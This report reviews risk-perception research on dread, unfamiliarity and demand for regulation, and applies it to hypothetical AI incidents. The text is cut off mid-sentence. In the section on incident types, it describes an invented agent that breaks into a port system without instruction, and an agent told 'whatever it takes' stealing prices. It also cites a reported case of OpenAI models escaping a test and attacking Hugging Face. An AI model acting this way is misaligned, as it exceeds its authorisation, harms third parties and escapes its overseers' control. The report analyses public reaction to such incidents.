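# Dread, novelty and public demand for regulation after different AI incidents

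## Three kinds of AI incident and the research that may predict the reaction

The public's response to an accident or attack depends on more than the damage. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied which features of a hazard alarm people and make them want government to restrict it. Their surveys have covered nuclear power, pesticides, handguns and many other hazards, and the results can help estimate how people will react when artificial intelligence (AI) causes harm or helps someone cause it. Suppose three AI incidents did the same amount of damage: a terrorist attack prepared with a chatbot's help, an intrusion by an AI system acting without permission, and a cyberattack by criminals using AI. Would the public demand the same amount of action after each?

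Older research suggests that accidents causing equal damage may not cause equal alarm. *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by the psychologists Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, describes a study in which 78 university students rated how serious an accident would be for each of 30 hazards, including bicycles, dams, microwave ovens and nuclear reactors. The students were told to assume that every accident caused the same deaths and other damage. Their ratings still differed between hazards, and were higher when an accident seemed a stronger warning of similar or worse ones to come. The public may react differently to news of a real accident than these students did to imagined ones, and the list of hazards dates from the early 1980s.

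### The three incidents

Terrorist misuse is an attack on people in which an AI system materially helped the attackers. For example, a small group with no training in chemistry might get a chatbot to guide it through making a poisonous gas, then release the gas in a railway station. The attack would not count if the group had used the chatbot only to look up train times.

In a rogue-agent incident, an AI system causes harm or breaks into another system when nobody instructed it to. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. For example, a shipping company might tell its agent to cut the time its vessels wait in port. The agent might then find a password for the port's scheduling system, log in and move other firms' ships down the queue, even though nobody at the company asked for a break-in or knew of one.

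In an AI-enabled cyberattack, people direct the attack and AI carries out all or part of it. For example, a criminal gang might use an AI system to break into a hospital group's network and lock the patient records, then demand a ransom.

These types differ in who wanted the harm and against whom, but they overlap because the technique may be the same. A rogue agent can commit a cyberattack, as the invented one in the port does. Booth (2026) reported a real case in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, in which OpenAI models broke out of a test and attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. Terrorists could use AI to break into the controls of a waterworks and poison a town, which would be both terrorist misuse and an AI-enabled cyberattack. Some cases are also hard to classify. If a manager tells an agent to get a rival's prices "whatever it takes" and the agent steals them, people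 will disagree about whether anybody instructed the theft.

Classifying an incident may also depend on facts that come out late. A break-in by a stray AI agent can look to the victim much like one by a gang, and the public reacts to what it believes at the time. Attribution, meaning the public's judgement of who or what caused an incident, can therefore be wrong.

### From accident records to questionnaires

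Much of the early research on acceptable risk was shaped by a 1969 article in the journal *Science* by Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles. Starr used death rates and economic figures, rather than asking people, to estimate how much risk society accepts in return for how much benefit. His method, called revealed preference, assumes that society has already found by trial and error roughly the best balance between the risks and benefits of each activity. If so, the statistics show what people find acceptable.

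Starr plotted the risk of death against benefit for several activities, with one curve for voluntary activities and another for involuntary ones. The gap between the curves led to the article's best-known claim, that for the same benefit, the public will accept risks roughly 1,000 times greater from something it chooses, such as skiing, than from something imposed on it, such as food preservatives. Starr also suggested that acceptable risk grows with about the cube of the benefit, so an activity twice as beneficial could be eight times as dangerous and still be acceptable.

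Starr's figure of 1,000 did not hold up when Otway and Cohen (1975) reanalysed his data in *Revealed Preferences*. His involuntary curve rested on four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so the position of that point along the benefit axis was arbitrary. Otway and Cohen left it out and fitted a line to the other three. Risk then rose with about the sixth power of benefit, compared with the 1.8th power for voluntary activities. Lines with such different slopes must cross, so no single ratio can describe the gap between them. On these fits, each doubling of the benefit shrinks the gap by a factor of nearly twenty.

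Otway and Cohen said that three points are too few to support a sixth-power law either. One assumption could shift a point a long way. Starr valued electric power at about $1,000 per person, while another reasonable method gave about $100. Otway and Cohen called any numerical ratio between voluntary and involuntary risk speculative, though they accepted that personal control and the chance to avoid exposure are important in determining which risks people tolerate. They also noted that Starr had included proper caveats, which people who cited the work often left out.

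Even a sound ratio would do little to separate the three AI incidents, because the commuters in the station, the firms whose ships lost their place and the patients whose records disappeared all had no choice. If the public reacts differently to the three, something besides choice must explain much of the difference.

Otway and Cohen also raised a deeper problem with revealed preference. Accident records cover the risks that existed but not how people saw them at the time, and people can hardly be said to accept a danger they have never heard of. Psychologists responded by asking people for their own judgments, and in 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues published a survey covering 30 activities and technologies. The approach grew into what researchers call the psychometric paradigm, in which people rate many hazards on many qualities and researchers look for the few dimensions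 behind the ratings. Its aims, according to *Perception of risk* (1987), include anticipating how the public will respond to hazards.

Slovic and colleagues report that people tended to say the current risks of most activities were too high, which is hard to reconcile with Starr's premise that society has already found the best balance. The answers gave some support to another of Starr's points, since people were willing to tolerate more risk from activities they saw as highly beneficial. But besides voluntariness, familiarity, control, catastrophic potential, fairness and knowledge of the risk all seemed to affect what people would accept.

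Surveys have their own weaknesses, because respondents' answers have no consequences for them and the questions are hard. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the 1978 survey with Americans recruited online in 2013. It kept the original warning that the task was "difficult, if not impossible", and that it resembled voting on legislation about nuclear power, handguns or highway safety. That resemblance is something of an advantage for studying public demands, because people also form their views on regulation from patchy information.

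Otway made a more pointed objection in 1982, this time with Kerry Thomas. As Slovic and colleagues recount it, the two argued that disputes over risk are really about whether the institutions making the decisions are legitimate, and about who gets the benefits and who gets the hazards. Slovic and colleagues replied that knowing how people think about risk can inform policy even if it cannot resolve every question. The objection still has some force for AI, because somebody who rates AI as very dangerous may be judging the companies that build it as much as the technology.

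### What makes a hazard alarming

The dread dimension combines felt horror, lack of control, involuntary exposure, and fatal or catastrophic consequences. Flying has most of these. A nervous passenger has no control over the plane and expects that a crash would kill everyone on board. The same passenger may cycle through traffic every morning without much thought. Fox-Glassman and Weber asked participants to rate risks from 1 (people can think about the risk fairly calmly) to 7 (people feel great dread of it as a gut reaction). Commercial aviation averaged 4.5 and bicycles 1.6.

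Unfamiliarity, which researchers call "unknown risk", covers hazards that seem new, unobservable, delayed in effect or poorly understood by science. A new food additive that might cause illness in twenty years would score high, unlike a kitchen knife. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* gives an example from 2000, when mad cow disease had just been found in a handful of German cattle. In a poll, 85% of Germans called it a serious threat to public health. Only 40% said the same in Britain, where the disease had killed more than 100 people but the public had lived with it for 14 years. The two countries differed in other ways too, including how fresh the story was in the news, so novelty may not explain the whole gap.

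Involuntariness is the degree to which a risk falls on people who did not choose it. For example, smokers choose the risk of cigarettes but also expose children in the same room to it. Catastrophic potential is a hazard's capacity to kill or harm many people at once. A train crash has this potential, unlike a fall from a ladder.

Both of these feed into dread, but they need separate names because a hazard can have one of dread's ingredients without the others. In the ratings that Fox-Glassman and Weber collected, railways scored 5.1 out of 7 for killing large numbers at once but only 2.5 for gut-level dread, while surgery scored 2.3 for killing large numbers at once and 4.6 for dread. An AI incident with a large possible death toll might therefore leave people fairly calm.

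All of these ratings are of standing hazards, such as aviation or pesticides in general. An incident is a single event with a date, victims and perhaps a culprit, so predicting how people will react to one from how they rate a hazard requires a further inference.

### Perceived risk, worry, demand and policy

"Public concern" can refer to perceived risk, worry, demand for regulation or policy outcomes, and none of these can safely stand in for another. For example, someone who reads about the attack on the hospitals may think another attack quite likely but not worry about it, and may want the law to require better security but live in a country that passes no such law.

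Perceived risk is how risky people say a hazard is, as distinct from measured deaths or losses. Worry is an emotional state. Researchers have sometimes measured one by asking about the other, but Sjöberg (1998) found in *Worry and Risk Perception* that the two correlated only weakly, even when the questions concerned the same hazard. In Sjöberg's account, judging a risk is more intellectual than worrying, and a person can do it without feeling much.

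Demand for regulation is how strongly people say they want government to restrict, supervise or ban something. It differs from perceived risk because restrictions have drawbacks. Fox-Glassman and Weber told participants that a risk is acceptable when making the activity safer would not be worth the cost, and that an unacceptable risk calls for serious action such as legislation. Handguns had the highest perceived risk of the 30 items, with a score of 77, yet the average answer was that their risk was about acceptable as it stood. Motor vehicles scored only 50, but participants wanted them to be roughly five to eight times safer. The handgun result is surprising because Democrats outnumbered Republicans three to one in the sample, though an average can hide disagreement, since people who would allow more risk offset people who want less. The sample was also small, with only 33 people rating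 risk. Earlier surveys had found a close correlation between perceived risk and the wish to reduce it. The handgun result shows that the two can diverge, but it doesn't establish how often this happens.

Sjöberg (1999), in *Consequences of perceived risk*, offers a reason why they might. People rated some trivial risks, such as catching a cold, as high as deadly ones, such as getting AIDS, or higher. That makes sense if "risk" means the chance that something will happen, and perceived risk did mostly follow probability. But demand for risk reduction mostly followed how severe the consequences would be if harm occurred. The same pattern appeared among home insurance customers. For AI, this would mean that a rare kind of incident could produce more demand for risk reduction than a common one if people expect the next case to be terrible. Their expectations need not match the damage already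 done, which is one way that equal damage could lead to unequal demands.

Worry may matter more for demand than this suggests. Baron, Hershey and Kunreuther (2000), in *Determinants of Priority for Risk Reduction*, questioned 122 members of a professional society for risk analysis and 150 people without that expertise. Worry largely accounted for why some of them wanted more action than others, and it depended heavily on how probable they thought the harm was. So probability, which has little direct influence on demand in Sjöberg's results, seems to affect it indirectly through worry. The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, because Baron and colleagues were explaining differences between people in their average desire for action. Comparing AI incidents instead requires explaining why the same person would want more done about one hazard than another.

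This report covers perceived risk, worry and demand for regulation, rather than enacted policy. Courts, budgets, lobbying and the electoral calendar all affect whether public demand becomes law, so a strong demand can go unmet for years, and a legislature can pass a rule that hardly anybody asked for. The report discusses policy only where the evidence on opinion makes no sense without it.

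## How dread and unfamiliarity are measured

Psychologists derive the dread and unfamiliarity dimensions from people's answers to narrower questions, such as whether a risk is new or whether it kills many people at once. They work out statistically which answers go together, then name each group for what they decide its answers have in common. "Dread" can be confusing because it names both a whole dimension and the single question about gut-level dread.

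### From questionnaires to a map

Researchers start with a list of hazards, which may include activities such as skiing, products such as spray cans and technologies such as nuclear power. They choose the qualities to measure and write a scale for each, usually from 1 to 7. Fox-Glassman and Weber, who kept closely to the 1978 wording, asked how far people could avoid death or serious injury "by personal skill or diligence". Another of their scales ran from new risks to old ones. Participants rated all 30 hazards on one scale before moving on to the next, giving 270 ratings each across the nine scales.

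The researchers then average the ratings across participants to get a table with one row per hazard and one column per scale. For every pair of columns they calculate the correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of ratings rise and fall together. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's data, involuntariness and controllability had a correlation of −0.80, which means the hazards people seemed to have least choice about were mostly also the ones they could do least to survive.

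When many scales correlate this strongly, nine columns hold much less than nine columns' worth of information. Factor analysis looks for a few underlying factors that could have produced the correlations. With two factors, the model is:

$$x_{ij} = \lambda_{j1} f_{i1} + \lambda_{j2} f_{i2} + e_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the average rating of hazard $i$ on scale $j$, in standard deviations above or below that scale's average. The two $f$ terms are the hazard's positions on the two factors. The $\lambda$ terms, called loadings, are the weights that connect the scale to each factor, and $e_{ij}$ is the error, the part of the rating that neither factor explains. A third factor would add one more term.

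When the factors are uncorrelated, a loading is the correlation between a scale and a factor, and its square is the share of the scale's variation that the factor accounts for. In the 2013 data, involuntariness had loadings of 0.64 and 0.65 on the two factors, so together they accounted for 0.64² + 0.65², or 83%, of the variation in its ratings.

Multiplying two scales' loadings on each factor and adding the products also gives the correlation the loadings imply between those scales. Controllability had loadings of −0.34 and −0.88, so its correlation with involuntariness should be −0.79, almost exactly the −0.80 in the data. The fit is looser for some other pairs, such as gut-level dread and catastrophic potential, where the loadings imply 0.80 but the correlation in the data was 0.68.

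Researchers must choose the direction of the axes before plotting the hazards. Rotating both axes by the same angle changes all the loadings, but the factors fit the correlations equally well and the distances between hazards stay the same. *Rating the Risks*, an early article on these surveys, used varimax, which rotates the axes so that each scale loads, as far as possible, heavily on one factor and lightly on the other. The 1978 survey and its 2013 repeat did not rotate the axes, so the first factor accounts for as much of the variation as any single factor can, and the second for as much as possible of what remains.

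### An invented example

Suppose a survey covers four hazards and four scales. On each scale, 7 is the alarming end: most dreaded, most catastrophic, newest and least understood by science. The average ratings come out like this:

| Hazard | Gut-level dread | Catastrophic potential | Newness | Unknown to science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virus laboratory | 6.5 | 5.5 | 7 | 5 |
| Large dam | 5.5 | 6.5 | 1 | 3 |
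| Artificial sweetener | 1.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 7 |
| Ladder | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 1 |

Gut-level dread and catastrophic potential correlate at 0.88, because the laboratory and the dam score high on both and the other two hazards score low on both. Newness and being unknown to science correlate at 0.60. The correlations of dread and catastrophic potential with newness and being unknown to science are all close to zero (0.11 or −0.11).

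Two factors account for 87% of the variation in this table. Gut-level dread and catastrophic potential each load 0.97 on the first factor and zero on the second. Newness and being unknown to science each load 0.89 on the second factor and zero on the first. A researcher would probably call the first factor dread and the second unfamiliarity. The laboratory scores +1 on both factors, and the ladder scores −1 on both. The dam scores +1 for dread and −1 for unfamiliarity, and the sweetener scores −1 for dread and +1 for unfamiliarity, so each hazard is in a different quarter of the map.

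The laboratory's rating of 6.5 for gut-level dread is 1.21 standard deviations above the average of its column. The model reconstructs this from the factors as 0.97 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 0.97, which is 0.24 too low. It also predicts 0.97 for the laboratory's catastrophic potential, but the actual figure is 0.73. Anyone who already has the laboratory's dread score learns fairly little from asking separately how many people it could kill.

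### What averaging leaves out

Slovic and colleagues averaged participants' ratings to make comparisons between hazards more stable, accepting that the averages would hide real disagreement between people. A single person's ratings contain mistakes, and some people avoid the ends of a scale however strongly they feel. Averaging removes much of this noise.

A pattern across hazards also may not hold across people. Slovic and colleagues tested this by reanalyzing ratings from 95 laypeople. For each of the 30 hazards, they checked whether people who rated it higher on a given quality also thought it riskier. The correlation between perceived risk and severity, meaning how likely a mishap is to be fatal, was at least 0.20 for 22 of the hazards. The correlation with gut-level dread reached that level for only 13, and the correlation with catastrophic potential averaged 0.11. They called this modest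 support for applying the theory to individuals.

The test was hard to pass because if everyone thinks nuclear power is dreadful, differences in dread cannot explain who finds it riskier. Gardner and colleagues sought a wider range of opinion in a separate study of nuclear power, whose 367 respondents included Sierra Club members, car wash workers and nuclear engineers. Slovic and colleagues report that many of the relationships found when comparing hazards also appeared in that study when comparing people. Still, the averages are better evidence about which hazards alarm a population than about which of its members will be alarmed. Knowing which hazards alarm people matters more for comparing three kinds of AI incident.

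### The 1978 survey

The 1978 survey by Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues had 76 participants, all members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, a civic organisation, or their spouses. Some judged the risks of the 30 activities and technologies, and the rest judged the benefits. They ranked the items, gave the lowest a value of 10 and scored the others against it, so an item judged twice as risky as the safest would get 20. Everyone then said whether each risk was acceptable. According to Fox-Glassman and Weber, half of these judgments were that the activity should be safer, 40% that its risk was acceptable, and 10% that it could be riskier.

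Finally, the participants rated every item on nine qualities:

- whether people take the risk voluntarily
- whether death comes at once or later
- how well the people exposed know the risk
- how well science knows it
- how much control a person has
- whether the risk is new or old
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- whether people can think about it calmly or dread it
- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

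Two factors explained 80% of the variation in the average ratings (59% and 21%). The first, named "technological risk", had high loadings for risks that seemed involuntary, uncontrollable, new, delayed and poorly known. The second, named "severity", mostly reflected whether a mishap would be fatal (loading 0.91). Gut-level dread loaded on both factors (0.67 and 0.60), as did catastrophic potential (0.62 and 0.55). The factors' later names, "unknown risk" and "dread", therefore suggest a cleaner split than the original result showed.

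Nuclear power was an outlier on both factors. *Rating the Risks* reports that it scored at or near the extreme on every undesirable quality, whereas people rated X-rays, which also involve radiation, as more voluntary, more familiar and less dreaded. Its record of deaths did not explain this reputation. The researchers asked people to estimate the number of deaths in an average year and how many times worse a disastrous year would be. Almost 40% gave answers that implied more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power in a disastrous year, and over a quarter gave answers that implied 100,000 or more. An official study of reactor safety had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths.

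A small civic group in one state does not represent the public well, but *Rating the Risks* reports similar results from other groups. Students, members of a business and professional club, and risk experts all rated the same 30 items. Their average ratings on the nine qualities were much like the League's, and the same two factors appeared in each group. But groups that agreed that a technology was new, catastrophic and dreaded could still disagree about how risky it was. The League members and the students ranked nuclear power first for risk, while the club members ranked it eighth. The experts' judgments of risk were closely related to annual deaths and unrelated to any of the nine qualities.

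### The map of 81 hazards

The best-known map, in *Perception of risk*, covers 81 hazards and uses more scales. Sacramento State's course page *Honors 101* sorts those scales by factor. The main components of the dread factor include involuntariness and catastrophic potential. The factor also covers whether a risk is unfairly distributed, threatens future generations, is growing or is hard to reduce. The unfamiliarity factor includes whether a risk is unknown to the people exposed and whether it is unknown to science.

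Slovic and colleagues give examples from each quarter of a map like this. Nuclear reactors, radioactive waste and DNA technology (an older name for genetic engineering) are high on both dread and unfamiliarity. Microwave ovens, antibiotics and water chlorination are unfamiliar but not dreaded. Dams, coal mining, commercial aviation and nerve gas are dreaded, though people think they understand them. Bicycles, power mowers and cars are low on both factors. Nerve gas counts as well known, even though few people have encountered it, because the factor concerns how well people think a risk is understood more than their personal experience of it.

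Several studies also found a third factor, the number of people exposed. Water chlorination, for example, exposes nearly everyone in a city, far more people than mountain climbing does. The third factor gets much less attention than the other two, partly because a two-dimensional map can show only two factors.

Involuntariness and catastrophic potential are both part of the dread dimension in the 81-hazard map. A forecaster who gives an AI incident points for dread, then adds points because the victims had no choice and because many people could die, would be counting much of the same thing three times. These qualities mostly rise and fall together across the 81 hazards, so the ratings cannot show how much each one contributes by itself. Separating them would take an experiment that changes one while holding the others fixed.

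### The same survey 35 years later

Fox-Glassman and Weber's repeat of the original survey is a rough test of what happens as hazards age, because many of the 30 items had been around for decades longer by 2013. They recruited 83 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and dropped eight who had clearly not read the instructions. The remaining 75 took about 90 minutes on average to finish.

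The survey replicated many of the 1978 findings. The 30 items ranked in a very similar order, with correlations between the two surveys of 0.83 for perceived risk and 0.91 for benefit. Two factors again accounted for most of the variation, 84% this time, but the factor loadings changed more. The table below names each quality by the alarming end of its scale, so a positive loading means that the factor rises as the quality becomes more alarming.

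| Quality | 1978, first factor | 1978, second factor | 2013, first factor | 2013, second factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Delayed | 0.70 | −0.45 | 0.83 | −0.18 |
| Unknown to those exposed | 0.88 | −0.39 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Unknown to science | 0.88 | −0.28 | 0.85 | −0.10 |
| Uncontrollable | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.88 |
| New | 0.87 | −0.14 | 0.88 | 0.31 |
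| Catastrophic | 0.62 | 0.55 | −0.18 | 0.85 |
| Dreaded | 0.67 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| Likely to be fatal | 0.11 | 0.91 | −0.70 | 0.67 |

In the 2013 study, catastrophic potential was strongly associated with the dread factor. Involuntariness was grouped with unfamiliarity in the 1978 study, split evenly between dread and unfamiliarity in 2013, and grouped with dread in the map of 81 hazards. It was not a separate factor in any of the three.

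Fox-Glassman and Weber noted that the second factor had grown from 21% of the variation to 37%, and suggested that 24-hour news might have given dread more influence. But the two surveys may have found nearly the same pattern, with much of the change coming from the angle at which the axes were drawn. Turning the 1978 axes by 30 degrees fits the data equally well. Gut-level dread then has a loading of 0.85 on the second factor and 0.28 on the first, and catastrophic potential has loadings of 0.79 and 0.26. Involuntariness also becomes more mixed, at 0.76 and 0.47. The second factor's share rises to 31%, although the survey answers are the same.

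The average ratings don't depend on the axes, so they are better evidence of what changed. On a scale from 1 (new) to 7 (old), the average for the 30 hazards rose from 4.4 in 1978 to 5.3 in 2013. People in the later sample also rated the risks as more controllable and better known, both to science and to those exposed. But the average for gut-level dread was 2.85 in 1978 and 2.84 in 2013. If the two samples are comparable, people came to see these hazards as much less new over the 35 years but, on average, still dreaded them about as much.

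Individual hazards moved in different directions. Nuclear power, once an outlier on unfamiliarity, ranked only tenth of the 30 hazards in 2013, partly because the factor itself had changed. In 2013, a higher rating for likely fatality lowered a hazard's unfamiliarity score (a loading of −0.70), and nuclear power had the highest fatality rating on the list. When asked simply how new each hazard was, people still rated nuclear power the newest. They also still gave it 5.3 out of 7 for gut-level dread, the highest score of any hazard, and 6.0 for killing large numbers at once.

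Pesticides and spray cans also became more familiar, and Fox-Glassman and Weber point to stricter rules on both in the intervening years. Vaccinations and school and college football became more dreaded and less familiar. Football is an old game, but people had learned from news about concussion how little anyone knew about its long-term harm. Familiarity can therefore fall as well as rise, and it depends only partly on a hazard's age. Years of daily use might make AI systems such as chatbots seem ordinary, or an incident might convince people that they had never understood them.

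Fox-Glassman and Weber warned that neither the 1978 nor the 2013 survey was large enough for a proper statistical comparison of the two maps. The 1978 participants were also a fairly uniform group, which the original researchers described as liberal and environmentally minded, while the 2013 participants came from across the United States. The 2013 participants agreed less about which hazards were riskiest, scoring 0.37 on a measure where 1 means complete agreement, compared with 0.50 in 1978.

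In the 2013 results, less familiar hazards were also seen as less risky, which complicates the idea that unfamiliar things seem riskier. More dreaded hazards were seen as riskier, as expected. The two effects were about equally strong, and together the two factors predicted about 60% of the variation in perceived risk. The result for unfamiliarity may be partly due to the question, which asked about the risk of dying, because handguns, smoking and motor vehicles are well-known killers.

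When Fox-Glassman and Weber entered all nine qualities as separate predictors, people rated newer hazards as riskier than older ones that were otherwise alike. They rated hazards as less risky when the people exposed knew less about them. Newness and lack of knowledge usually go together (their correlation was 0.86), so 30 hazards are too few to separate their effects with much confidence. The novelty of an AI incident might alarm people, but its score on the unfamiliarity factor would be weak evidence that it will.

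### Do the researchers' choices produce the factors?

Factor analysis can only find patterns in the ratings people give, and the researchers decide what to ask. In the 1978 survey, four of the nine scales were about time and knowledge: delay, newness, and how well science and the people exposed understood the risk. With so many overlapping questions, a large factor for unfamiliarity was almost bound to appear. The 81-hazard map has many more scales related to dread, and dread is its first factor. A factor's share of the variation depends partly on how many questions about it the researchers included, so it is a poor measure of how much the public cares about dread or unfamiliarity.

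None of the nine scales measures whether anyone meant to cause the harm or who is to blame for it. That omission was reasonable for a list made up mostly of technologies, sports and jobs, but it matters more for AI incidents. Intent is one of the main differences between a terrorist attack prepared with a chatbot and a break-in that an AI agent carried out without being told to. If people rated the two incidents identically on all nine scales, the method would put them at the same point on the map and couldn't explain any difference in the public's reaction.

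Slovic and colleagues offer good evidence that the factors don't depend much on the choice of hazards. The same factors appeared when laypeople and experts judged large, varied lists of hazards. Splitting nuclear power into separate hazards, such as uranium mining, waste transport and reactor accidents, made little difference. The psychologists Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky also found similar factors in ratings of 18 hazards that included diseases and natural disasters.

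This reply is weaker against the complaint about scales. A better test is to supply no scales, ask people only how similar two hazards are, and build a map that puts similar hazards close together. In two early studies with small sets of hazards, this produced maps much like those from factor analysis, but in Johnson and Tversky's study it did not. Their participants judged homicide to be similar to war and terrorism, although homicide was rated very differently from both on the usual scales. Overall, the judgments grouped hazards into recognisable kinds, such as diseases, accidents, violent acts and technological disasters.

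Similarity judgments have their own weakness, because people may compare hazards on grounds unrelated to risk. In another study, participants judged nuclear power and other electric power to be quite similar, perhaps only because both produce electricity. Slovic and colleagues concluded that there is "no universal cognitive map" of hazards. They defended the factor map as practical because a hazard's position on it predicts perceived risk and the desire for regulation quite well.

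Johnson and Tversky thought similarity might better predict how people respond to new evidence about a risk. Their example was the Tylenol poisonings, in which someone tampered with a common painkiller. The poisonings seemed to raise fears about other nonprescription medicines, but not about foods, which would have been just as easy to poison. If people think about AI incidents the same way, a gas attack planned with a chatbot might make them more afraid of other terrorist attacks, and a break-in by a stray AI agent might make them more afraid of other AI agents.

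## Does dread predict demand for regulation?

According to Slovic and colleagues, a hazard's position on the factor map predicts what people want done about it, and dread matters most. The higher a hazard scores on dread, the riskier people think it is, the more they want its risk reduced, and the more they want strict regulation to reduce it. Slovic made the same claim in 1987 in *Perception of risk*. It implies, for example, that people would want stricter rules for nuclear reactors than for bicycles, even if bicycles kill more people.

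Slovic and colleagues illustrated the pattern by redrawing the 81-hazard map with larger dots for the hazards people wanted regulated more strictly. Their claim was about laypeople, and they presumed that experts judged the need for regulation by annual deaths, as they judged riskiness.

### The prediction as an equation

A simple regression can express the claim:

$$D_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{Dread}_i + \beta_2\,\text{Unfamiliarity}_i + \varepsilon_i$$

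Here $D_i$ is the average demand for regulation of hazard $i$, perhaps on a scale from 0 to 100. Dread and unfamiliarity are the hazard's factor scores, in standard deviations above or below the average hazard. The constant $\beta_0$ is the demand for regulation of a hazard that is average on both factors. The coefficient $\beta_1$ is how much more regulation people want for a hazard that is one standard deviation more dreaded but equally familiar, and $\beta_2$ is how much more they want for one that is one standard deviation less familiar but equally dreaded. The error term $\varepsilon_i$ covers everything else that affects demand.

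Suppose $\beta_0$ is 50, $\beta_1$ is 20 and $\beta_2$ is 5. In the earlier invented example, the virus laboratory scored +1 on both factors, so its predicted demand is 50 + 20 + 5 = 75. The large dam scored +1 for dread and −1 for unfamiliarity, which gives 65. Predicted demand is 35 for the artificial sweetener and 25 for the ladder. With these coefficients, people want much stricter rules for the dam than for the sweetener, even though the sweetener is newer and scientists know less about it.

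If demand is also measured in standard deviations and the two factors are uncorrelated, each coefficient equals the correlation between that factor and demand. The squares of the two correlations then add up to R², the share of the variation in demand that the factors account for. For instance, correlations of 0.8 and 0.2 would give an R² of 64% + 4% = 68%. A factor with a weak correlation therefore adds little to the prediction.

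Slovic and colleagues claim that $\beta_1$ is positive and larger than $\beta_2$. Their claim leaves open whether $\beta_2$ is small, zero or negative.

### How well the factors predict

The best-documented results are for perceived risk. *Aggregate, Disaggregate, and Hybrid Analyses of Ecological Risk Perceptions* (Willis, DeKay and colleagues, 2005) calculated R² from correlations that Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein published in 1985. For 30 hazards, dread and unfamiliarity together accounted for about 50% to 61% of the variation in laypeople's average risk ratings, but only about 4% of the variation in experts' ratings. In two further studies that used students and longer lists of hazards, these two factors and exposure to the risk together accounted for 76% to 79% of the variation.

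Across the same 30 hazards, Slovic and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between perceived risk and the desire to reduce it, and one of 0.68 between perceived risk and gut-level dread. These two results are compatible with a correlation between dread and desired risk reduction anywhere from 0.12 to 0.98, so they do not establish that dreaded hazards are the ones people want made safer. If dread affected demand for risk reduction only by making hazards seem riskier, the correlation would be 0.68 × 0.81, or 0.55, and dread would account for about 30% of the variation in demand.

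Willis and colleagues measured attitudes to regulation directly, though only for environmental hazards. They surveyed 125 people, including students and staff at Carnegie Mellon University, about 83 hazards such as acid rain and pesticide spraying. Among other things, they asked whether current government regulation of each hazard was too lenient or too strict. Six factors predicted the average answers: ecological impacts, human impacts, human benefits, aesthetic impacts, scientific understanding and controllability. Dread was not one of them, partly because the researchers had chosen questions suited to environmental damage. So the general method can predict demand for regulation, but dread may not be among the predictors when the questions are different.

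### What unfamiliarity adds

Unfamiliarity seems to add little to the prediction of perceived risk. In Slovic and colleagues' data for 30 hazards, perceived risk had a correlation of 0.05 with familiarity and −0.05 with voluntariness, which had been so important to Starr. Its correlations with how well the risk was known to science and to the people exposed were both 0.24, so each would account for about 6% of the variation by itself.

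A weak correlation can hide a real effect if something else cancels it out, so it helps to hold the other qualities fixed. Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, did this by running separate regressions for gut-level dread and perceived risk. They used average ratings of 84 products, technologies and activities, based on responses that Slovic and his colleagues had collected from 175 people.

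Newer hazards were more dreaded (a correlation of 0.42) and seemed riskier (0.23). But when Gregory and Mendelsohn accounted for the other qualities, the coefficient of newness fell to 0.09 for dread and close to zero for perceived risk, and neither was statistically significant. The same thing happened to involuntariness, which they suggested might stand in for other qualities, such as whether the people who bear a risk also benefit from it.

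This analysis tested newness more than unfamiliarity as a whole. Gregory and Mendelsohn dropped the question about how well scientists understand a risk because they doubted that the public could answer it. They also didn't analyse demand for regulation. Still, the results fit Fox-Glassman and Weber's 2013 survey, in which respondents saw less familiar hazards as less risky. The most reasonable starting assumption is that $\beta_2$ is close to zero.

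### Averages and individual people

Lennart Sjöberg, a psychologist at the Stockholm School of Economics, argued for years that the factors explain much less than they appear to. One of his main complaints was about averaging. Willis and colleagues recount that he wrote in 1996 that the high explanatory power of the usual approach "is really mostly a function of aggregation". When he used nine of the standard scales to predict how risky individual people thought each of 36 hazards was, the scales explained an average of 22% of the variation between people, and no more than 43% for any hazard.

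Gardner and Gould (1989) got similar results in *Public Perceptions of the Risks and Benefits of Technology*. They interviewed 1,021 residents of Arizona and Connecticut, the first large, representative samples of Americans in this kind of research. They used ratings of each hazard's number of deaths, catastrophic potential, dread and scientific understanding to predict how risky a person thought it was. According to Willis and colleagues, the four ratings accounted for 29% of the variation on average, ranging from 14% for nuclear weapons in one state to 46% for handguns in the other. Gardner and Gould also asked which safety regulations people found acceptable, and the answers did not split neatly by the usual social and demographic groups.

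A small invented survey shows how averages can fit so well when individuals fit so badly. Five people rate three hazards from 1 to 7, first for dread and then for how strictly they want the hazard regulated:

| Person | Kitchen knives | Gas boilers | Chemical plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1, 2 | 2, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Ben | 2, 5 | 3, 6 | 4, 7 |
| Carl | 3, 1 | 4, 2 | 5, 3 |
| Dina | 4, 3 | 5, 4 | 6, 5 |
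| Eve | 5, 4 | 6, 5 | 7, 6 |
| Average | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 5, 5 |

The three averages lie on a straight line, so the correlation between average dread and average demand is 1. But among the five people rating chemical plants, knives or boilers, the correlation for each hazard is only 0.2, and dread accounts for 4% of the variation in demand. Ben isn't very frightened of anything but likes strict rules, while Carl is more frightened and dislikes them. Averaging cancels out these differences between people and leaves the differences between hazards.

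The table also shows that all five people want the strictest rules for the hazard they dread most, and each person's ratings for the three hazards lie on a straight line. So dread does matter to individuals, even though it is a poor guide to whether Ben wants stricter rules than Carl.

Willis and colleagues made this distinction the core of their reply. One of them was Baruch Fischhoff, who had led the 1978 survey. They pointed out that the critics had changed two things at once. The critics had stopped averaging, but they had also stopped comparing hazards and started comparing people. Some studies have changed only one of these:

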